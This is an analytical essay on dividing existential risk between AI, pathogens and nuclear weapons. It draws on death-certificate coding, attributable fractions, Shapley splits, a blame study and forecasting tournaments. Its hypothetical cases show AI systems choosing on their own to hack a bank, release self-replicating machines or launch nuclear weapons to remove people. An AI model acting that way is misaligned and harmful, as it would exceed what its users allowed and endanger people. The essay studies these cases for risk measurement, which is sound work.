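Health statistics need one main cause for each death. According to the World Health Organization's *Cause of death*, an international conference decided in 1948 that the main tables should use the underlying cause. The organization defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for accidents and violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

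WHO's guide to the current International Classification of Diseases, *ICD-11 MMS*, illustrates this with death certificates. A doctor writes the immediate cause on the top line, what led to it on the next line, and so on down. In one example, the lines read pneumonia, a broken hip, and "tripped on carpet", so the trip is the starting point. In another, a person bleeds to death after losing a leg under a bus, and the chain starts with the bus. A separate part of the form is for conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of the chain.

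WHO traces a death back to the start of the chain of causes because preventing an early cause also prevents everything that would have followed. If someone trips on a loose carpet, breaks a hip and develops pneumonia, a hospital can treat the pneumonia, but securing the carpet would have prevented the broken hip as well. WHO also classifies some conditions this way. It kept skin wounds among the injuries, despite a proposal to move them to the chapter on skin diseases, because prevention will focus on whatever caused the wound.

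The rule has exceptions where another choice makes the statistics more useful. If hardened arteries throughout the body lead to narrowed heart arteries and then to a heart attack, coders select the heart attack, although the hardened arteries came first. Coders also don't always follow a chain back to a trivial condition. In one example, a person with a migraine takes too much paracetamol and dies of liver failure, and the coder does not choose the migraine. WHO admits that some of its coding instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but it tells countries not to correct them on their own because their figures would no longer be comparable.

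When one condition is chosen as the underlying cause of death, the others are kept on record. Coders first give a code to every condition on the death certificate, which is called multiple-cause coding, and WHO says that both the underlying cause and the full set should be recorded. Researchers can then study details that the main table of causes of death omits, such as avoidable complications. When someone dies of an injury, the code for the external cause comes first, followed by the code for the main injury. A fatal stabbing is therefore counted as an assault in the main table, and the wound is also recorded.

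A similar rule for catastrophes would class the replicator and launch cases as attacks by an AI and list the machines or the warheads second. It would class the pathogen case as an attack by a person. It would probably attribute the false-alarm case to the AI's misreading. The rivalry case would most likely still count as a nuclear war, since a doctor who certifies a soldier's death doesn't trace it back to the diplomatic quarrel behind the war.

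Death certificates are a better model for how to record the causes of a catastrophe than for how to establish them. A record of a catastrophe could likewise have one main entry, chosen by a public rule, with the rest of the chain kept beside it. But a doctor can examine a body, and statisticians can compare millions of certificates to see whether fewer people are dying after tripping on carpets. Nobody has a series of past extinctions to compare, and the chains in the five cases are imagined. No organization can make everyone classify catastrophes by the same rule, as WHO can for deaths, and that authority is much of why the medical rule is useful.

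The case for starting with the agent is stronger when the agent is an AI trying to get people out of the way. If one method is blocked, the AI might look for another, whereas a loose carpet poses no further danger to someone who has stepped over it. Breaking the AI's chain at the weapon could therefore achieve less than breaking a disease's chain halfway. But the start of the chain is only a good target if people know how to act on it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give an AI exactly the intended goals, whereas a laboratory can lock up its equipment today. Even WHO moves the label along the chain when a later link is more useful, as in the heart-attack exception.

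### What people say when an AI robs a bank

Psychologists have begun to test which cause people choose when an AI is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which hacking emptied hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, with losses in the millions. The stories differed in what a user and a widely used AI had each done. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one, a graded version of the but-for test.

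In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on its own to hack the bank. They rated the AI higher than Brown for both causality (80.4 against 42.2) and blame (78.4 against 45). They also thought the AI was more necessary for the loss, putting the likelihood of the loss at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown.

In the second study, which compared three versions of the story with about 160 people, the ratings depended much more on who chose the crime than on who set the goal behind it. When Brown told the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts, the order reversed, and the AI scored 62.2 for causality against 82 for Brown. When Brown asked only for money, the AI again scored higher. In the third version, the AI set its own goal as well. Brown told it only about his political plans and his need for funds,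 and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. The ratings were almost the same as when Brown had asked for money.

The third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table gives the average causality ratings from the second and third studies.

| Version of the story | Participants | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
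| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 54 | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 56 | 51 | 80 |
| AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 52 | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 78 | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 82 | 93 | 27 |

In all five versions, participants named whoever made the last free decision as the main cause, provided that an AI following an explicit order isn't deciding freely. Choosing whoever was nearest to the loss predicts their answer in four versions, but not when the human orders the hack. Choosing whoever began the chain does much worse. The but-for ratings don't explain why participants named the human as the main cause when the human gave the order, because they thought the loss about as unlikely without the AI as without the human.

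Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as having less autonomy than a human. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues (2024), in which one human told another to do something wrong. Participants in that experiment generally treated the person who carried out the act as the cause, perhaps because a human can refuse. Swapping the roles also showed that participants judged humans and AIs differently for the same conduct. A human who chose to hack the bank scored 93, while an AI that made the same choice scored 80.

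The fourth study added the AI's developer. 81 people read one version and 78 read the other. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could help attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, the developer had not tested the AI properly. Averaged over both, participants rated the developer at 71 for causality, above the AI at 64 and the user at 62, although the developer was far from the crime. People who see an AI as the main culprit evidently still look for a human behind it. Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings, especially when he had asked only for money, and left the AI's largely unchanged.

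In the fifth study, 160 people read stories that split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic" tool, which carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, the tool scored 78, the model 69 and Brown 25. Brown had scored 51 for the same request in the second study, where the story had a single AI. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed total between the parties, but splitting the AI in two still roughly halved Brown's score. How finely a list of risks divides one contributor may likewise change how important the others seem.

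These results fit some of the five cases better than others. The replicator and launch cases resemble the story in which the AI sets its own goal, so people would probably call them AI catastrophes. In the pathogen case, the human both chooses the crime and releases the virus, so people would probably rate that human even higher than they rated Brown when he gave the order. The false-alarm and rivalry cases have no close counterpart, because in the bank story the AI never makes an honest mistake and no government acts out of fear of another.

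A theft is also very different from the death of a tenth of humanity. Banks can repay customers, and courts are used to deciding which of a few people was responsible. Participants read that investigators had confirmed what everyone did, but a forecaster has to guess. Carro and Lagnado caution that their findings depend on context and may not apply beyond their British and American sample. Earlier research on blaming AI gave mixed results. In studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the system more than the human, but in a study set on a farm, they blamed a robot less than a human who had made the same decision.

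No participant rated a weapon, which is the main gap in using these studies to choose between AI risk and the risk of the weapon. Participants compared a user, a developer and an AI or its parts. The tool in the fifth study comes closest to a weapon, and it scored higher than the model that planned the hack. But the story described the tool as acting autonomously, which a virus or a warhead doesn't do. A direct test would ask people to rate an AI and the self-replicating machines it released.

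## Can the total risk be divided between categories without counting some of it twice?

Forecasters could agree on the probability of every kind of catastrophe and still publish different figures for AI risk, depending on how they classified cases where an AI uses a pathogen or a nuclear weapon. The table below shows how large the difference can be, using invented probabilities of an existential catastrophe this century.

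| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI causes it by other means | 2% |
| An AI causes it with a pathogen | 3% |
| An AI causes it with nuclear weapons | 1% |
| People cause it with a pathogen, without AI | 1% |
| People cause it by nuclear war, without AI | 3% |
| Total | 10% |

At most one of the five possibilities can happen, so their probabilities can be added without counting any risk twice. The replicator case, in which an AI builds and releases self-replicating machines, comes under "other means". To keep the arithmetic short, the table has no row for people using an AI to design a pathogen, and it assumes that AI has no effect on wars between people.

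Classifying by agent puts the first three rows under AI. The other two go under the weapon, as they would on a list like Bostrom's. Classifying by means puts only the first row under AI. Classifying by involvement counts an AI's use of a pathogen under both AI and pathogens.

| Rule | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agent | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| By means | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
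| By involvement | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

AI is the largest risk when the forecasters classify catastrophes by agent and the smallest when they classify them by means, although the catastrophes are the same. If the "other means" were all self-replicating machines and the list had an entry for nanotechnology, classifying by means would reduce AI's share to zero, even though an AI would cause six in ten of the possible catastrophes.

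The involvement figures add up to 14% because the 3% and the 1% each count twice. This is a problem only if someone treats the sum as the total risk. Bostrom's method of adding up the probabilities of the disasters and subtracting the sum from one would then give humanity an 86% chance of avoiding them all, when the correct figure here is 90%.

### How much risk would vanish

Epidemiologists have the same trouble with diseases that have several causes. They often measure a cause by its attributable fraction, the share of cases that would vanish if the cause were removed and everything else stayed the same. For a catastrophe, the formula is:

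attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the factor) ÷ risk now

Without AI, the total in the table falls from 10% to 4%, so AI's attributable fraction is 60%. Without pathogens it falls to 6%, and without nuclear weapons it also falls to 6%, so each of these has a fraction of 40%. The three fractions sum to 140%. (They assume that an AI without a pathogen gives up, when it might turn to another weapon.)

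The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained in the 1970s why such sums have no upper limit. He pictured each way of getting a disease as a pie whose slices are causes that together produce the disease, but don't if any slice is missing. *The causal pie model* retells his example of the lights at home, which need a bulb, a wire, a switch turned on, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of the five would put out the lights, so each is 100% responsible, and together they add up to "500% causality".

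The worked table has five pies, one for each row. AI is a slice of three of them, and pathogens and nuclear weapons are each a slice of two. Every pie also needs a slice for the failure to stop the disaster in time. Removing that slice would prevent every catastrophe in the table, so its attributable fraction would be 100%, and naming it would raise the sum from 140% to 240%. The sum therefore depends on how many slices someone names. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is a real example of a slice found in every pie for a disease. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, nobody can get tuberculosis without it, but it is never enough alone.

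Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, so it is a mistake to subtract one from 100% to find how much is due to other causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes an example from breast cancer research, where people took a fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to imply that the other 75% of the disease had no known cause. In the worked table, AI has a fraction of 60%, and pathogens and nuclear weapons have 40% each, for a total of 140%.

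Where categories overlap, the same harm can be prevented in more than one way. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, points out that some heart disease results from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together, and so counts under all three. Health officials can then choose which to tackle. Similarly, either a reliable method of controlling AI or a reliable defence against pathogens would remove the 3% risk of an AI using a pathogen. A government that paid for both and added up their separate benefits would count that 3% twice.

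Attributable fractions can also miss a cause entirely. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished excess cases, which would not have happened without the exposure, from etiologic cases, to which the exposure contributed. If an AI kills everyone with self-replicating machines but has a virus in reserve, the extinction is an etiologic case for the machines. If the virus was certain to work, the extinction would have happened without the machines, so it is not an excess case and the machines' attributable fraction is zero.

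### How engineers rank the parts of a reactor

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations use fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They call the smallest combinations that would be enough to cause the accident "minimal cut sets". These are much like Rothman's pies, and a single pump may appear in dozens of cut sets.

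A component's Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. For the worked table this again gives 60%, 40% and 40%. Engineers don't expect these figures to sum to 100%, because they use them to decide which part to improve rather than to divide up the blame.

Another measure, risk achievement worth, is the number of times larger the risk would be if a component were certain to fail. It can rank components very differently. Suppose the 1% risk of an AI using nuclear weapons comes from a 20% chance that an AI tries to start a nuclear war and a 5% chance that launch controls fail to stop it. Failed controls then contribute to only a tenth of the total risk. But if the controls always failed, the 1% would become 20%, and the total would rise from 10% to 29%. A safeguard that nearly always works contributes little to present risk, so a list of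 the largest contributors could omit a safeguard that should be kept.

### Making the shares add up

One way to get shares that sum to 10 is to remove the factors one after another and assign each the fall in risk when it is removed. Epidemiologists call these shares sequential attributable fractions. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines them by what would happen to each person if an intervention changed some risk factors and left the rest alone.

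The reduction in risk attributed to each category depends on the order in which the categories are removed. Removing AI first lowers the risk by 6 points. Removing pathogens next lowers it by only 1 more, because the AIs that would have used them are already gone. If pathogens are removed first, the risk falls by 4 points. The table shows all six orders.

| Order of removal | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
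|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pathogens, nuclear | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| AI, nuclear, pathogens | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Pathogens, AI, nuclear | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Pathogens, nuclear, AI | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear, AI, pathogens | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Nuclear, pathogens, AI | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Removing AI first gives the same figures as classifying by agent, and removing it last gives the same figures as classifying by means, so the dispute between the two rules is in effect about the order of removal.

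The bottom row is the Shapley split, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains of cooperation fairly among the players of a game. It averages over all possible orders instead of choosing one. In this example, dividing each overlapping row equally gives the same result. AI gets its own 2 points, half of the 3 it shares with pathogens and half of the 1 it shares with nuclear weapons, for a total of 4.

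*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same method to divide the risk of an extreme event among the individual actions that led to it. The paper proves that the shares sum to the total risk above a safe baseline, and that an action that never affects the risk gets a share of zero.

However, the Shapley split is a poor guide to what an intervention would achieve. It gives AI 4 points, but removing AI would lower the risk by 6. Removing pathogens would lower it by 4, not 2.5, and removing nuclear weapons would lower it by 4, not 3.5. The split also understates the effect of removing a pair. It gives AI and nuclear weapons 7.5 points together, but removing both would lower the risk by 9. It is right only for removing all three, where the reduction is the total risk, which is already known.

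In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used real data to try to divide responsibility for lung cancer in a worker who had smoked and breathed in asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% for those with both. Without smoking, the worker's risk would have been 0.67% instead of 4.51%, so 85% of the risk is attributable to smoking. The same calculation attributes 79% to asbestos, for a total of 164%.

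To get shares that sum to 100%, Luo and colleagues divided responsibility equally between smoking and asbestos when the cancer needed both exposures, and also when either would have been enough alone, as with two hunters who each fire a fatal shot. This assigned 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos, and the rest to the worker's background risk. The Shapley method gives the same figures.

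Luo and colleagues also tried rules other than equal division, using the same cancer rates each time. When they treated careless exposure at work as more blameworthy than smoking, asbestos had the largest share, at 56% to 57%. When they gave smoking more weight, its share was 61% to 62%. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule open because it depends on the legal or practical setting.

The worked table involves a similar choice, because an AI and a weapon share 4 of the 10 points. Classifying by agent gives AI all 4, classifying by means gives it none, and the Shapley split gives it 2. Someone who thinks a scheming AI is more to blame than a virus might prefer to give AI all 4, but that judgement about blame won't help predict how many lives a better vaccine would save.

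Courts sometimes assign responsibility without regard to how much each cause contributed. Luo and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about a cancer that followed exposure to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. Exposure at work multiplied the risk by only about 1.18, which implies an attributable fraction of around 15%. The court still held the employer fully responsible because it had "materially increased the risk".

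The total can be divided without counting anything twice or choosing which category gets the overlap. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns a weight to each kind of causal pie instead of each exposure, and the weights sum to 100%. In the worked table, the weights are the five rows as shares of the total, such as 20% for AI by other means and 30% for AI with a pathogen. But this method gives no single figure for AI. It also becomes unwieldy with long lists of factors, since ten factors can combine in 1,023 ways, though most of those combinations would be too unlikely to matter.

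### Is there only one category?

In *Existential Risk is a single category*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Rafael Harth argued from four premises that people should stop trying to divide the total risk.

1. Existential risk is the probability of a certain set of outcomes, such as human extinction.
2. No standard definition of those outcomes, Bostrom's included, refers to their cause.
3. Several factors can contribute to the same outcome. For example, nuclear weapons might lead to a partial collapse of civilisation, after which an extremist group ends the world with an engineered virus. Whether this counts as nuclear risk or bioterrorism is "neither well-defined, nor does it matter".
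4. Someone who is considering an intervention wants to know how much it would change the total probability, whether its effects are direct or indirect.
5. The useful question about climate change, or anything else, is therefore how much it contributes to existential risk, and not whether it "is" an existential risk.

The second premise is true but doesn't prove much. The definition of death doesn't mention a cause either, but statisticians sort deaths by cause using a public rule. They could do the same for the nuclear collapse and the virus, so the question in the third premise has an answer once people agree on a rule. Harth's claim that the answer doesn't matter is stronger, and it depends on the fourth premise. A person deciding whether to work on AI or on pathogens can use the figures of 6 and 4 points from the worked table without deciding where the overlapping 3% belongs.

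One commenter doubted that the idea was useful in practice, since nuclear war and climate change arise in such different conditions that no single policy could prevent both. Harth, who had not claimed that one could, replied that the usual way of speaking leads people to say that climate change isn't an existential risk but might contribute to others, and then to treat its indirect effects as a different kind of thing. A climate specialist who accepted his view would still work on the climate, but would estimate everything climate change adds to the total risk instead of the chance that it will be the "easily recognized primary cause" of the end of the world.

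In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a fuller version of the commenter's concern. Misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and reckless competition start in different ways and may need different safeguards. They accept that these pathways interact, but don't think this is a reason to combine them into "one universal risk equation". This is compatible with Harth's view, because he wants to add up the effects on one total and doesn't assume that they all come about in the same way. Harth would agree with their warning that blocking a step on one pathway doesn't show that overall risk has fallen, since other pathways may remain open.

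Another commenter objected that Harth's wording assumed an intervention could only reduce risk. A climate policy that slowed economic growth might leave societies less able to cope with disasters, and so increase risk. Harth conceded that he should have written "affect" instead of "mitigate", but thought the example supported him, because someone who looked only at "existential risk from climate change" could see that figure fall and not notice that the total had risen.

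The same commenter argued that science works by isolating factors, and that direct effects are much easier to study than indirect ones. Harth answered that his approach still lets people isolate a factor, as long as they don't ignore part of what it does. The commenter thought it was a delusion to believe anyone could look more than 50 years ahead without ignoring some effects.

The commenter is surely right about that, since nobody can trace every consequence of a carbon tax. But forecasters should leave out the effects they expect to be small, and category boundaries don't reliably show which effects those are. In the worked table, 4 of the 10 points lie where an AI and a weapon overlap, and a specialist who studied only one category might dismiss them as outside their field.

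### Measuring a risk factor

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) includes a way to measure what Harth wanted to know. Ord explained it in an interview published as 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. The formula is the top half of the attributable fraction:

contribution of a factor = total existential risk now − total existential risk if the factor were removed

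Ord applied this measure to war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. That makes the contribution of such a war about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He thought the risk from asteroids was far below 1%, so by this measure great-power war contributes more to existential risk than asteroids do. The two can be compared even though a war might do its damage indirectly, because both figures are changes in the same total.

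The formula is especially useful for the rivalry case, in which two states race to build the strongest AI and a crisis between them ends in nuclear war. This counts as a nuclear catastrophe whether we classify by agent or by means. Suppose that 1 of the 3 percentage points for nuclear war in the worked table comes from crises that the states would have settled if they had not been racing. Removing the race would lower the total from 10% to 9%. The race therefore contributes 1 point, as much as the row for AIs that use nuclear weapons.

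Developers who are racing may also cut corners on safety. If calmer development would prevent a third of the catastrophes that AIs cause, the race adds another 2 points, bringing its contribution to 3. If the states built no advanced AI at all, the total risk would fall by 7 points, 6 from AIs themselves and 1 from the crises. "AI's contribution" could mean the 3 or the 7, so anyone who uses Ord's formula has to say what they imagine removing.

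Hostility between the two states is also a risk factor. In a friendlier world they would have settled the same crises, so the same point of risk can be attributed to both the hostility and the race. Ord accepted that contributions "don't have to add to one" for this reason. He said that once people have removed one factor, removing a second may reduce the risk by less than its estimated contribution.

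Like the but-for test, his formula requires an estimate of what would have happened without the factor. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, raises the problem of estimating such effects for events with little or no precedent.

Ord worried instead that people might use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do, because almost anything good, such as better education, probably lowers existential risk a little. He feared that effort would be spread thinly over popular causes and drawn away from neglected dangers where a few people could achieve a lot.

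A contribution can also look small because many other people could do the same damage. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) measures the risk from a superintelligent AI by how much it would shorten civilisation's expected lifespan, given how many people can already end civilisation on their own. Its example is an AI a hundred times as likely to end civilisation as any one molecular biologist. If 3,000 biologists already have that ability, building the AI adds as much risk as training another hundred, and the AI accounts for about 3% of the combined danger. This result depends heavily on the number of biologists. If only ten had that ability, the same AI would account for about 91%.

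## What do forecasts count as AI risk?

The categories in real forecasts are seldom as separate as the rows in the worked table. Organisers usually ask for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then for the chance that nuclear weapons or pathogens will. An AI might use one of those weapons, so the answers may include some of the same events. The amount of overlap depends on what "cause" means in each question.

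### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their figures. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

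A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters:

| Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
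| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any source | 9.05% | 1% |

The tournament's AI experts were far more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, with median forecasts of 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so their record gives no reason to prefer either one. The forecasts are also old. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Math Olympiad in 2035, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

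The nuclear question counted deaths that nuclear weapons caused directly or through a nuclear winter. The organisers used a version of the but-for test for causation. Nuclear weapons counted as a cause only if the event would have been extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the year before. If the weapons "could have failed unexpectedly" without dramatically lowering the event's probability, they were not a cause.

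Under this rule, it doesn't matter who launched the weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that an attack by terrorists would count too. It excluded accidental detonations, but not deliberate launches in response to a false alarm. The false-alarm and rivalry cases would therefore both count as nuclear if enough people died.

The launch case, in which an AI with its own goal brings about a nuclear launch, would also count as a nuclear catastrophe, as long as the AI has no other weapon. If it also has a virus that is certain to work, the warheads fail the test, just as the self-replicating machines did when the AI had a virus in reserve. The catastrophe then doesn't count as nuclear, even though nuclear weapons caused all the deaths.

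If the virus had only a 70% chance of working, people could reasonably disagree about whether failed warheads would have lowered the probability dramatically. The rules leave such disagreements to a panel of experts.

Applied strictly, the rule has the odd effect of making the 4% for nuclear weapons depend on what else an AI could do. An AI that could cause a catastrophe only by launching nuclear weapons adds to that figure, but a much more capable AI, with several ways to kill billions of people, adds little or nothing to it, even if it would choose nuclear weapons.

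The one-year limit also settles a case that Harth thought had no well-defined answer, in which a nuclear war leads to a partial collapse and an extremist group then ends the world with a virus. If the virus comes more than a year after the war, the end of the world doesn't count as nuclear.

The AI extinction question asked for the probability that AI "will cause" extinction or reduce the population to below 5,000. If "cause" means the same here as in the nuclear question, the AI in the launch case counts as a cause whether or not it has a second weapon, because nobody else was going to kill those people. The event then counts under both AI and nuclear weapons if the AI has one weapon, as it would if we classified by involvement, but only under AI if it has a reliable second weapon, as it would if we classified by agent.

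The teams' written arguments quoted by Hadshar show that participants were thinking of other dangers on the list when they estimated AI risk. One team asked what would stop an AI from building self-replicating nanobots, although it knew that Drexler had retreated from his warning about grey goo. The same team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of whether it can start a nuclear war, then decides to prove itself by starting a real one. Another team reported that many of its members were thinking of a "super pathogen" that an AI develops or releases, by accident or on purpose.

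Some participants doubted these routes. One team thought a new pathogen would take a lot of laboratory work, and wasn't sure that anyone, however intelligent, could make one that killed a tenth of humanity. The team questioned whether an AI could do it, not whether the deaths would count as AI risk. Participants who discussed the nuclear question listed the effect of advanced AI among their uncertainties, so AI influenced their thinking about both figures.

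### Looking for overlap in the totals

The five medians for a catastrophe from a particular source add up to 7.98%, less than the 9.05% for a catastrophe from any source, which was a separate question. If participants had counted the same events under two headings, the sum might be expected to exceed the total. The lower sum might suggest that they kept the categories apart, but it doesn't prove it.

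One reason is that the total includes dangers that have no row of their own, such as extreme climate change. Those dangers account for about 1.1 points if the rows don't overlap, and about 3.1 if 2 points of AI risk are also counted in the figures for weapons. The table is consistent with both.

Another reason is that medians don't add up as probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters give these percentages, and each thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that an AI causes with nuclear weapons:

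| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Both together | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cleo | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The medians for AI and nuclear weapons add up to 4, less than half the median total, although all three forecasters believe the categories overlap.

Unlike Ana and Ben, real participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported when it announced the results. When estimates rise and fall together like this, the medians for the separate risks come closer to adding up to the median for the total risk. The pattern might mean that people were counting some events twice, but general pessimism would also produce it.

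The pathogen figures are even harder to compare with the rest. The funders worried that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about catastrophic pathogens in a separate survey, without teams or written arguments. Experts thought an engineered pathogen much more likely to kill vast numbers of people than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about the particular ways it might happen, which were laboratory leaks and attacks by states or non-state actors. Williams, who wrote up the biological results, found this mismatch puzzling.

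One explanation Williams offers is that the experts were also thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose, and assumed this wouldn't count as an attack by a non-state actor. The tournament defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation with no official ties to a government, so it's unclear whether an AI would count as one. The other explanation is that some participants may never have compared their overall estimate with their estimates for each route. Only seven biological experts completed the final survey, so the mismatch between these estimates may not mean much.

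Overlap is unlikely to explain why the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a source of catastrophe. If we removed every war started by an AI from the nuclear figure, AI would overtake nuclear weapons only if those wars made up about 1.9 of AI's 2.13 percentage points, or nearly nine in ten AI catastrophes.

The extinction figures are more informative. The figures for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to 0.084%, while the figure for AI is 0.38%. If the weapon figures include extinctions that an AI causes with those weapons, then less than a quarter of AI's figure can come from them. In that case, the superforecasters expected an AI either to kill everyone mainly by other means or to have so many weapons that it didn't need any particular one. Alternatively, they may have left AI's attacks out of the weapon figures. The calculation is rough, because medians don't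 subtract exactly either.

### The 132% sum

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks what would be responsible if a catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Each possible cause has its own question, and forecasters can answer as many as they like.

One reader added up the answers as they stood at the time:

| Cause, if a catastrophe occurs | Probability |
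|---|---|
| AI failure | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Other causes | 21% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Sum | 132% |

The reader wanted to know how much of AI risk was really the risk of AI-made bioweapons, and took the extra 32 points as a rough measure of all the overlaps. The reader guessed that about half of the biotechnology catastrophes would also count as AI failures, which gave an overlap of roughly 15 points, almost half of AI's 34. This seemed suspiciously high to the reader, and it seemed even stranger that hardly any catastrophes would be left for AI alone if all 32 extra points were overlaps with AI.

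The "almost half" comes from the guess, not the sum. If only a fifth of biotechnology catastrophes also counted as AI failures, the same 132% would be compatible with about 16% of AI risk being biological. The sum does show that overlap between AI and biotechnology can't explain all of the excess over 100%, since the excess is 32 points and biotechnology accounts for only 27.

Much of the excess more likely comes from different people answering each question. Metaculus had 468 forecasters on the AI question in June 2026, compared with 222 on the biotechnology question a year earlier and 269 on the climate question in January 2025. Someone who worries about engineered viruses may answer the biotechnology question and ignore the rest. Even someone who answers every question doesn't have to make the percentages add up to 100.

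The probabilities of two kinds of catastrophe could also add up to more than 100% because both could happen, even if no single event fits both categories. For example, forecasters might expect a nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity in 2030 and an engineered pandemic to do the same in 2060.

The excess has probably changed since the reader did the sum. The forecast for AI had fallen to 25% by June 2026. The latest available figures for the other causes are older. Metaculus put biotechnology at 23% and nanotechnology at 2.5% in July 2025, and climate change at 10% in January 2025. If the other three causes stayed where they were, the sum is now about 122%. By the reader's method, almost a third of the overlap has disappeared, though forecasters may just think AI is a less likely cause than they did before.

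Even AI's share of the risk depends on which figures people use. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post, says the series gives AI nearly half of the total risk. That is close to AI's share in an alternative set of forecasts, in which the site gives more weight to people with better track records. In September 2023, those forecasts gave AI a 6.16% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, out of 12.7% for all the listed causes.

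Someone would have to ask forecasters about the overlap directly, because it can't be calculated from their existing answers. One such question would be "If a catastrophe occurs, will it involve both an AI failure and an engineered organism?"

### What "unaligned AI" and p(doom) include

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from "unaligned artificial intelligence", 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. His AI category depends on the AI's goals, because it covers only "unaligned" AI. It includes the replicator and launch cases, whatever weapon the AI uses, but not the pathogen case, where the AI does what a murderer asks. The pathogen case fits best under engineered pandemics. The launch case could also be called a nuclear war, but Ord gave nuclear war only 0.1%, so he can't have counted much of his AI risk there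 too.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a narrower estimate, originally 5% by 2070. It covers only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power, and Carlsmith notes that there are "lots of other ways" to worry about AI, including other existential catastrophes.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a much broader question, the probability of "future AI advances causing" human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was also 5%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). But the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

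All of these estimates would include the replicator case. The pathogen case separates them:

| Estimate | What it counts | Figure | Does the pathogen case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | 10% | No |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking, misaligned AI by 2070 | 5% | No |
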